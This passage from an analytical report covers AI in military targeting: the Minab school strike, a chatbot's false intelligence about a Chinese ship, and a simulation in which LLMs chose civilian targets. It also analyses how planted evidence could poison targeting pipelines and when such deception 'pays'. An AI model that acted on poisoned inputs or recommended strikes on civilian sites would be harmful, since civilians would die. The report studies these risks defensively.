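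The assumption that the material is genuine is doubtful even without an adversary. One study in the survey estimated that about 9% of the content in professional open-source intelligence communities on Twitter was misinformation. Fourteen of the surveyed studies dealt mainly with collecting information and twelve with analysing it, but only six with verification and four with human review. Only one measured how often an open-source intelligence system made things up, and its figure of 4% came from a private dataset that outsiders cannot check.

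The survey is limited to hand-picked, published studies, and one of its main examples is an agent that its lead author had developed. Armed forces may have run secret tests that it doesn't cover.

A useful test for targeting would have to include true claims of military use as well as false ones. An agent that rejected every report of soldiers in a hospital would have a false-conclusion adoption rate of 0%, but it would miss cases like the Ukrainian care home where soldiers had moved in. Most of these experiments count only the false claims that agents accept. Gyevnár and colleagues also report three cases of the opposite error, in which their audit advised against using genuine datasets.

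## How a wrong classification passes human review

After an intelligence agent or an analyst labels a hospital a command post, several people can still prevent the strike, including other analysts, a lawyer and a commander. Two American errors in 2026 show how such reviewers perform in wartime. Missiles hit an Iranian school that a US database still listed as a military site, and officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship shortly before it was due to begin. Nobody has reported planted material in either case, but planted material would have to pass the same kinds of checks.

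### What reviewers have in front of them

Reviewers mostly work from summaries and from sources that a person or program has selected for them. An entry on a list of candidate targets may give only a label, a location and perhaps a confidence score.

Confidence scores are easy to misread. If an image-recognition model labels a building a barracks with 95% confidence, this means at best that about 95 in 100 such labels were right when the developers tested the model. The score doesn't reflect whether the picture is recent or whether the soldiers have moved out. High confidence in a language model's summary of a false post may also be justified, but only as a measure of how well the summary matches the post.

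Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators also have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also recalls that in 1988, before such software existed, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 passengers, and that later investigations blamed an overwhelmed crew. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

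Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. A reviewer may think the software is more capable than any analyst, or may assume it has done a check that nobody designed it to do. The second belief is harder to notice because a reviewer can hold it without having a strong opinion about the software.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect if they all work from the same data. Suppose that each reviewer misses a visible error with probability *m*, that there are *n* reviewers, and that a share *h* of errors is invisible to all of them because the material they share contains no trace of it. If the reviewers miss visible errors independently, then:

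*share of errors that pass = h + (1 − h) × mⁿ*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three reviewers each miss 20% of visible errors. If all errors are visible, 0.8% pass. If 10% are hidden errors, which no reviewer can catch, 10.7% pass, and a fourth reviewer lowers this only to 10.1%. Trust between reviewers also weakens the checks. If all errors are visible but the second and third reviewers each miss half of those that reach them, because a colleague has already approved the file, the share that passes rises from 0.8% to 5%. These examples show why reviewers' access to new information matters more than the number of people who sign.

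### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The site had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the school was within the same walled compound as the base.

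The conversion was visible in satellite images. According to The New York Times (2026), the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances and blue and pink walls. A Bloomberg investigation, summarized in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), found a football pitch and playground markings in an image from 2018. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

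American databases nevertheless listed the compound as a military site. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US inquiry had traced the error to "target coding" that Central Command had received from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets. The coding labelled the school building as a military target. The investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached the command.

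The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst had flagged the change years earlier, in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which staff develop targets, so the people who built the strike package never saw the note. Staff later reviewed the building several times but did not update the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

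Old imagery only partly explains the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. A picture taken seven years before the strike would date from about early 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the painted playground were already there. Unless the military's picture was much poorer than the commercial ones, a careful look should have revealed a school, as the analyst's note from that year suggests. The larger failure seems to be that the analyst's correct observation never led to a change in the record.

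The military can test such records through target vetting, an optional procedure in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the opening strikes of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

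Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly rely on outdated imagery. Bryant said the first picture and data an officer receives are "just the start", and called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

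Few specialists were available to recheck targets. Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% over recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At ten minutes per target, the one person left on Central Command's team would have needed about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to review them. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a total of 5,500 US targets by 11 March.

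Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day left less time for extra confirmation. But the record had been wrong for roughly a decade, mostly in peacetime. A slower opening assault would have given reviewers more chances to find the error, but not necessarily access to the 2019 note.

### The dead and the official position

Counts of the dead differ. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gave at least 165 civilians. Middle East Eye quotes an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman referring to 168 "little angels", implying that all were children. Torpey gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while O'Connor, in late November, gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The ministry's number is close to other early totals for all victims and well above the other counts of children.

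The U.S. government has not formally accepted responsibility for the attack. President Trump blamed Iran in March, but in June said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that mistakes happen. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information and a meeting.

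The Pentagon had still not released its own findings on 26 November, although officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been all but complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office or to a supplier.

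All these accounts attribute the error to stale data, and none reports a deception. The open web was more accurate than the military's database here. A rule that analysts should always trust official records over public material would have left the error in place, which is one reason experts now propose automated checks against public maps (see the section on defences). The next section covers a separate dispute over images of Minab.

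### What AI did at Minab

People classified the compound as military when it was a military site, and the label stayed in place after the school opened. AI does not appear to have made the original mistake. According to Torpey, staff later fed the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes.

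Officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. If this account is right, they may have taken the software's recommendation as a sign that the intelligence had already been checked. They might have asked a human colleague who passed on the list when anyone had last looked at the building.

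The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes an earlier CNN report that is hard to reconcile with this account. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. Both reports could be true if the alerts appeared in a program other than Maven or reached different people. A new alert might have helped staff who wrongly assumed that Maven would warn them, but it would not have done much to stop senior officials who had decided to ignore alerts.

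Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven could have done more, but not that the new features would have caught the error at Minab, since they would have needed access to the 2019 note, a newer picture or the school's public traces.

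The role of language models is unknown. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was used in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public account establishes that Claude or any other language model assessed the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what role AI had played in identifying the site, and as of September it had not answered publicly.

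### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a second error, which began with a chatbot. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a trade-press summary of the CNN story, describes an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to write the findings up as a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made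 the claim look like ordinary analysis.

Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. One source thought the episode "almost started a war". Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of how officials examined the report more closely just before the operation, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the error about the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific responded to its questions.

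No account of the episode mentions planted input. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the claim a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made it up. Because the chatbot had also processed public material, outsiders cannot completely rule out that false information in it contributed, but there is no evidence that it did.

The public accounts also leave out why officials looked more closely. The check may have been routine, or someone may have asked for the evidence because the prospect of boarding a Chinese vessel alarmed them. If the political stakes prompted the check, a clinic listed among hundreds of targets might not have been checked the same way. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for verifying AI output.

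### Models that chose civilian targets without being deceived

An experiment with older models gives little reason to rely on another possible safeguard, the model's own refusal to recommend a strike on a civilian site. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, where the models acted for nations in conflict and chose actions over many turns. All three selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

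LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also scored how much civilian harm the models tolerated, based on simulated casualty values for their choices. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so testing each model on a single decision could have missed the worst behaviour.

These models were well behind the leading ones by late 2026, and Drinkall did not claim to predict how proprietary systems adapted for military use would behave, so the percentages should not be read as a current error rate. The study also did not test classification, since nobody had tricked the models into thinking that a school was a barracks. It matters for review because a commander may assume that software recommending a strike has already weighed the site's civilian character. For these models, at least, that assumption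 would have been unsafe, and a successful deception would have added a second problem.

### How the same checks would handle planted evidence

The Chinese ship was saved because someone opened the underlying intelligence. This check works well against an invented claim because the reviewer finds nothing to support it. With content poisoning, the links lead to posts or pictures that appear to support the claim, so the reviewer must also find out who posted them and how that person could know. This takes longer and may require someone who speaks the language or can phone the hospital.

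At Minab, a new check of overhead imagery would probably have been enough to catch the wrong classification, because the visible playground was inconsistent with a military site. The same check would be less useful against a false report of fighters in a hospital basement, because overhead imagery doesn't show what is inside the building.

Checks for old information might miss planted material, because it would usually be new, and could even help an adversary. After Minab, staff have good reason to distrust old entries and to welcome signs that a building has changed its use, so a false report that soldiers have taken over a school would look like the kind of update that was missing. A feature that flags contradictions would be more useful, as long as reviewers investigate conflicts between a new post and a no-strike entry instead of simply preferring the newer source.

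Hospital staff may see a false claim that their building is a military site and deny it within the hour, and an analyst may record the denial. But if the record is in a system that the targeting staff do not use, the strike goes ahead on the false claim alone. This failure requires no skill from an adversary, and better detection of fakes would not fix it.

How often the checks catch a wrong classification is unknown. Newspapers report the strike that killed children and the boarding that nearly happened, but not the weak nominations that analysts reject. The two cases show that a wrong classification can pass several reviews, but they don't show whether planted evidence would be more or less likely to pass than an honest mistake.

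Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The risk is greater with deception, because investigators who find that a target was a working hospital would still have to trace the false classification to its first source to learn whether someone had planted it.

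## Provoking a strike in order to publicize it

Someone who plants a false report about a hospital may want pictures of the strike more than the destruction of the building. The weaker side in a war often cannot stop enemy airstrikes, but it can publicize the damage. If the outcry costs the enemy allies or brings a ceasefire closer, the weaker side may gain more from the strike than it loses. American strategists worried about this long before generative AI. According to *Disappearing the Dead*, a study of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US strategic writing since the early 1990s had been full of speculation about how adversaries might exploit news coverage.

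### Provocation in theory

In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Kydd and Walter describe provocation as one of five strategies that terrorist groups use. A group attacks a government to goad it into a military response that harms civilians in the group's home territory. Most of the people the group claims to represent are less hostile to the government than the group is, and a brutal response may change their minds. For years, the Spanish government answered attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA with repressive measures against the Basque community. This turned many Basques against the government, including some who did not condone the attacks.

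Two models that Kydd and Walter discuss explain why a harsh response would change moderates' minds. David Lake argues that the response gives moderates information about what kind of leaders are in power and whether those leaders would negotiate with them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson add that a government reveals that it does not care about civilians' welfare when it could respond precisely but chooses not to.

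A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works, and why deception complicates it. Suppose residents think there is a 30% chance that the attacking government is indifferent to civilian lives. They expect an indifferent government to bomb a working hospital with probability 20%, and a careful one to do so by mistake with probability 2%. After a bombing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the government is indifferent:

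*(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 81%*

Now suppose residents learn that someone planted evidence so convincing that an indifferent government would bomb the hospital 60% of the time and a careful one 50% of the time. The same formula puts the probability that the government is indifferent at about 34%, barely above the starting figure. The deceiver needs people to blame the attacker's character, which they are much less likely to do once they know about the deception.

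Kydd and Walter think provocation works only against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A genocidal government would destroy the people whose support the provoking group wants, while a government that never harms civilians indiscriminately cannot be provoked. Planted evidence widens the range of governments that can be provoked, because it could mislead even an air force that tries hard to avoid hospitals. It also undermines the remedy they recommend, a precise response based on good intelligence, by corrupting that intelligence.

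It is unclear how often groups plan for such a response. Carter (2015), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, says scholars know very little about whether groups choose their tactics to provoke a forceful response or to avoid one, and that existing theory is consistent with both. Osama bin Laden claimed this intent directly in November 2004, when he boasted that it was "easy for us to provoke this administration", but he was speaking three years after the September 11 attacks and had an obvious reason to present America's later troubles as part of a plan.

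### When a deception would pay

A party has an incentive to plant false evidence and draw a strike only if

*p × V > C + e × L*

Here *p* is the chance that the deception leads to a strike, *V* is the strike's political value to the deceiver, *C* is the cost of the deception, *e* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss from exposure. In the table, *V* is 100 and *L* is 40, in arbitrary units. All the numbers are invented.

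| Situation | *p* | *C* | *e* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 5 | 20% | 2 | 13 | No |
| Cheap fabrication | 2% | 0.5 | 20% | 2 | 8.5 | No |
| Fast targeting | 10% | 5 | 20% | 10 | 13 | No |
| Cheap fabrication and fast targeting | 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 10 | 8.5 | Yes |
| The same, with better attribution | 10% | 0.5 | 50% | 10 | 20.5 | No |

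In this example, the deception is worthwhile only if fabrication is easy and targeting is fast. Fast targeting raises *p* because it gives hospital staff less time to deny a false claim and reviewers less time to find the denial. A better chance of tracing the material to its maker makes the deception no longer worthwhile. This matters more as fabrication gets easier, because the risk of exposure is then almost the only deterrent left.

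Attribution cannot deter a party that has nothing to lose from exposure. This might be true of a group whose reputation is already so bad that another scandal would make no difference. If *L* is zero, even a 2% chance of a strike is worth a fabrication cost of 0.5.

The inequality also assumes that exposure is equally likely whether or not a strike follows. In practice, investigators have much more reason to trace a false claim after an attack. If they do so only then, the condition becomes

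*p × (V − e × L) > C*

With a 2% chance of a strike, the left side is 1.84 at a 20% chance of exposure and 1.6 at 50%. Both exceed the cost of 0.5, so the deception is still worthwhile for the deceiver even with better attribution. Tracing false claims that led to no strike would therefore be a much stronger deterrent than investigating only the strikes that happened.

Fabrication takes little effort, so it can also be attempted repeatedly, but each attempt risks exposure. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 2% chance of provoking a strike, the chance of at least one strike is about 33%. If investigators also have a 20% chance of exposing each attempt, they have about a 99% chance of exposing at least one.

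Nobody has measured these quantities for planted evidence. The closest research, on *V*, is about whether one side's killing of civilians helps the other side.

### Whether civilian deaths help the other side

Condra and Shapiro studied this question in Iraq in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012). They combined records of 168,730 insurgent attacks with data on civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a group that draws on media reports, hospitals and morgues. The data covered each of Iraq's 104 districts weekly from February 2004 to February 2009.

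Districts with more fighting have both more attacks and more civilian deaths, so simply comparing districts would be misleading. Condra and Shapiro instead compared changes from week to week. They reasoned that, after accounting for recent violence, whether a stray round killed someone was largely chance. If so, a rise in attacks the following week is probably an effect of the deaths. As a check, they tested whether future deaths predicted current attacks and found that they did not.

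They also matched district-weeks with similar recent histories of violence and found that each civilian killed by the US-led Coalition led to about 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents the following week. The median incident killed two people, which works out to about 0.9 extra attacks in an average-sized district. The effect lasted two to five weeks.

The direction of this result is better established than its size. The paper's main regression gives about 0.003 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each death, roughly one-sixtieth of the matched estimate. The paper is also inconsistent about where the effect occurred. Its abstract reports no reaction against the Coalition in districts of mixed ethnicity, but its regressions show a statistically significant effect there and not in Sunni districts. The matched estimates show a significant effect in both.

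Killing civilians also hurt the insurgents. In the main regression, attacks on the Coalition fell in the week after insurgents had killed civilians, although the matched estimate is too weak to confirm this. Condra and Shapiro think attacks change because residents tell the authorities less about insurgents after the Coalition kills civilians, and more after insurgents do. Later work with declassified records supports this: *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) found that Coalition forces in Iraq received fewer tips after government forces had accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents had killed them.

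Shapiro and other colleagues found a similar pattern in Afghanistan. He estimated, according to RFE/RL, that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

This research shows that killing civilians can hurt the side that does it, but it is weak evidence that arranging such deaths would benefit a deceiver. One extra attack is a small military gain from the deaths of two residents, and a deceiver would probably hope for more. *Do the Means Match the Ends?* mentions recruits, foreign sponsors and shelter among sympathetic civilians, which weekly counts of attacks do not measure directly. The counts also do not measure foreign opinion or pressure for a ceasefire. The Iraq and Afghanistan studies also concern insurgencies in which soldiers depended on tips from local people, so the results may not apply to an air campaign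 against another state.

### The deceiver's own losses

The most obvious objection is that the victims may be the deceiver's own people. If *D* is the value the deceiver places on those lives and the hospital, the expected gain falls to *p × (V − D)*. In the one case in the table where deception benefits the deceiver, a *D* of 20 would reverse the result. Many leaders would judge the loss far greater than any gain in publicity and would never consider such a plan.

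This objection is weaker if the deceiver is not from the community that suffers. A foreign intelligence service or a rival faction may not care who is in the hospital. At Azizabad, if the accusations against the warlord known as Mr Pink were right, he profited from the deaths of a rival's people and did not need publicity.

Exposure could hurt the deceiver if residents blame them for the deaths. In *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, a later summary of their research, Condra and Shapiro (2014) say that publicizing the harm insurgents do to the people they claim to represent can reduce support for the insurgents. But their Iraq study found no reaction against insurgents in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. Loyal supporters might also forgive a deception or refuse to believe the evidence for it, though this is an inference, since the study covered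 civilians killed by insurgents, not strikes they had provoked.

Exposure also harms people who had no part in the deception, because people may not believe the next real victims. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a July 2026 study by Alimardani and Rigot for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran. A pro-Israel commentator posted it in April 2026 as evidence of the Iranian government's massacres of protesters that January. Fact-checkers exposed the picture as fake, but the massacres were real, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the government dismiss genuine documentation of them.

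Distrust can also put civilians in immediate danger. Alimardani and Rigot report that during Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025, many Iranians doubted Israeli evacuation warnings, and fake emergency alerts circulated alongside real ones. Residents had to guess whether a warning meant that bombs were coming.

A country at war may also have no need to provoke a strike, because an enemy that hits thousands of targets will probably hit some civilian sites by mistake. Publicizing those strikes carries no risk that someone will uncover a plot. Iran, for example, got pictures of a bombed school without deceiving anyone.

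### Real and fabricated pictures of Minab

American missiles hit the school in Minab because of outdated records, and there is no evidence that Iran drew them there. The dispute over the pictures still shows what happens when a government publicizes a strike that really killed children.

A few days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts belonging to government opponents in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot note the irony that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and now had its genuine evidence dismissed the same way. They say the burden of proof then fell on the victims.

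Fabricated pictures circulated at the same time. Full Fact examined one, shared by the British MP Zarah Sultana and others, that supposedly showed parents leaning over their children's bodies. Several shrouds carried identical portraits, and some people in the background had impossible limbs. The account with the earliest known copy said it had shared the AI picture "symbolically" to reflect the scale of the tragedy. Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026) also traced a widely shared funeral picture to an account that later disclosed using AI.

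Such a picture may have been meant as a tribute, but without its caption it can be used to argue that the victims are fake. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media-watch group, reported that Iran's embassy in Austria had shared an AI-generated picture of a dead schoolgirl's backpack. The group cited the picture in accusing Iran of disinformation, and complained that Western coverage had left out how close the school was to a Revolutionary Guard complex. The complaint has some support. *Information Manipulation During the Early Days of the War* (2026), ASL19's collection of Persian-language fact-checks, says Iranian state sources left out nearby military sites when they reported civilian deaths. But the fake picture is not evidence about who died in the school, and the nearby base did not make the school a military site.

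Some fakes closely imitated real events. Genuine photographs show Iran's national football team holding up school bags in March in memory of the victims. A later picture of a player with a pink backpack was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*. Posts also claimed that a video of the missile hitting the school came from Peshawar in Pakistan, but ASL19 found that the video was real. The Iranian flag on the building matched verified pictures of the school.

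Despite the confusion, analyses by Bellingcat, The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN had all found by March that the United States had probably carried out the attack, according to PolitiFact. They used satellite images, verified videos and US statements about where American forces were operating. The research group Forensic Architecture and Sky News later found that the neighbourhood was attacked a second time while families and rescuers were on the ground, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*.

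Alimardani and Rigot argue that a fake can succeed even if checking exposes it, because doubt has time to spread before the correction. Their examples make this plausible, but they did not measure how many people changed their minds or for how long. The investigations of Minab also suggest that online doubt need not stop a well-documented case.

### False claims that real victims are fake

The "liar's dividend", a term from 2018, is the benefit of calling genuine evidence fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. President Trump's answers about Minab are a prominent example of how an official can use this doubt. In March, he blamed Iran, though three current and former defence officials rejected the claim, according to The Intercept. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July he suggested the evidence was "AI". That would not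 explain why American investigators had found US forces likely responsible.

Other people have fabricated evidence that real images are fake. In April 2024, someone edited a photograph of an injured man at al-Shifa hospital to give him a third leg, and others shared it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An investigator found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

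A similar method uses technical-looking analysis. On 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, together with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the images were probably AI-generated. Two specialists consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) doubted that the heatmaps came from any real forensic tool. A second photographer captured the same scene from another position seconds later. Kouchari posted unedited and edited versions side by side, but expected that no amount of proof would convince his accusers.

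Such doubts can be more useful to an attacker than a full rebuttal. A government accused of bombing a hospital may say that fighters were inside, that the victims are actors, or that the enemy planted the evidence that misled its analysts. Each claim is sometimes true, and all are easy to make. The last is especially convenient because it lets the government admit the strike while shifting the moral blame to the other side. The next section covers whether it also shifts legal responsibility.

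### Evidence of deliberate provocation

There is no publicly documented case in which someone planted false material to draw a strike onto a civilian site and then publicized the deaths. ETA and al-Qaeda used real attacks as provocation, rather than this kind of deception. The informants accused over Paktia and Azizabad would have gained from a rival's death even without publicity. Armies have often accused their enemies of operating from hospitals, sometimes correctly, but fighters who really operate from a hospital have not planted false evidence that they do.

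The subject and timing of one faked picture from the Iran war raise suspicion. It appeared to show air-defence equipment in the yard of Karimian Primary School in Shahin Shahr, Isfahan province. ASL19 found that someone had added the vehicles digitally. An uncropped copy had a visible Google Gemini mark, the vehicles were too large to fit through a normal school entrance, and the school posted a video of its empty yard. According to The Atlantic's *The Fog of AI*, the picture circulated the day before the strike on Minab and prepared people to see the bombed school there as a legitimate target.

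That effect on the public is possible, but nobody seems to have measured it. There is also no evidence that anyone involved in targeting saw the picture. Its maker is unknown and may only have wanted to accuse Iran of hiding weapons among children, which would not require a strike. The picture is evidence that someone was willing to fabricate military use of a named school as war approached, but not that they were trying to get the school bombed.

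To prove that a strike was deliberately provoked, investigators would need false material reliably dated to before the attack, evidence that it influenced the decision to strike, and a link between its makers and a plan to cause the strike. A party's eagerness to publicize its dead is not enough, since people with real victims do the same. Outsiders may find the posts and sometimes trace the accounts, but usually only the attacking force can show what its analysts relied on. If a government says the enemy tricked it but keeps the whole targeting file secret, outsiders cannot check the claim.

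## Who is responsible under the law of war

A government that bombs a hospital may still be responsible even if it proves that the enemy planted false evidence that the hospital was a military target. The attacking force has its own duty to check what it is about to hit, even when the enemy has deceived it. The deceiver's legal position is harder to work out, because states wrote the main rules for people who fire weapons themselves.

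Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed, so the protocol bound none of them as a treaty in the 2026 war. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding, still applied to all three and includes the duty to verify targets. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect hospitals, bind every state.

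### The attacker's duty to verify

Under Article 57 of the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations, according to *Scenario 27* of the Cyber Law Toolkit. The toolkit is a collection of invented cases with legal analysis, hosted by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre in Estonia.

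The standard therefore varies. A patrol under fire from a building can check far less than a planning staff with three days and its own satellites. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war-crimes tribunal called the obligation "high but not absolute", as Van Benthem (2021) notes in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*.

In one part of Scenario 27, a state relies on flawed intelligence and aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood, although its surveillance equipment should have identified the target precisely. CCDCOE considers that a simple error of judgement would not breach the duty to verify. But this state could be in breach even if it honestly believed the target was military, because it had the means to check. In the case of the invented hospital, an air force would be in the same position if it had a drone available and the hospital's telephone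 number but acted on social-media posts alone.

*The principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, adds that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of harm to civilians and must consider changes on the ground. The same reasoning applies to an old record of a building's use, like the one behind the Minab strike.

### Doubt about a civilian building

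Article 52 also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, has no military use.

The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status as a rule of customary law. The Pentagon's 2015 law-of-war manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", as quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. The revised manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Israel accepted the presumption in principle when states were negotiating the protocol, but held that it applied only if the commander had significant doubt.

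The presumption is a weak defence against planted evidence because it applies only while the attacker has doubts, which the deceiver is trying to remove. Under the revised American wording, a false post counts as available information until someone exposes it. In the earlier example of five posts about rocket launchers, an analyst who mistook copies for independent reports might have too little doubt for the presumption to protect the site.

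### Hospitals and the required warning

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017), treaties have protected medical units since 1864, and this protection also applies in civil wars. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if it is used for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning goes unheeded. The warning must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Keeping small arms taken from wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, so a hospital may still be protected even if a genuine photograph shows rifles in a ward.

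A warning can also expose a deception, because it reaches people who know whether the claim is true. Doctors who learn that an air force suspects a command post in their basement can deny it, send pictures or ask the Red Cross to visit. If they were ordered to evacuate without being given a reason, they would not know what to deny.

If a hospital is falsely claimed to contain a command post, it cannot comply with a warning to remove it. An attacker who sees no fighters leave might then mistakenly conclude that the hospital has ignored the warning. The attacker should treat a specific denial as a reason to check again, even though a hospital that did shelter fighters might issue the same denial.

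### When a deceived attacker has an excuse

In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, one state attacks another's power grid and plants clues that incriminate a third state. The victim then retaliates against the third state. CCDCOE concludes that the victim is legally responsible for this retaliation. International law has no general excuse for a state that acts on a mistake of fact, even if another state deliberately caused the mistake.

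A state's responsibility for mistakenly attacking a civilian site can depend on what it knew or intended, if the rule in question makes that relevant. The duty to verify targets seems to be such a rule, since it requires only what is feasible. An attacker who did everything feasible and was still deceived has not breached it. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who makes a reasonable mistake also avoids breaching the separate ban on attacking civilian objects.

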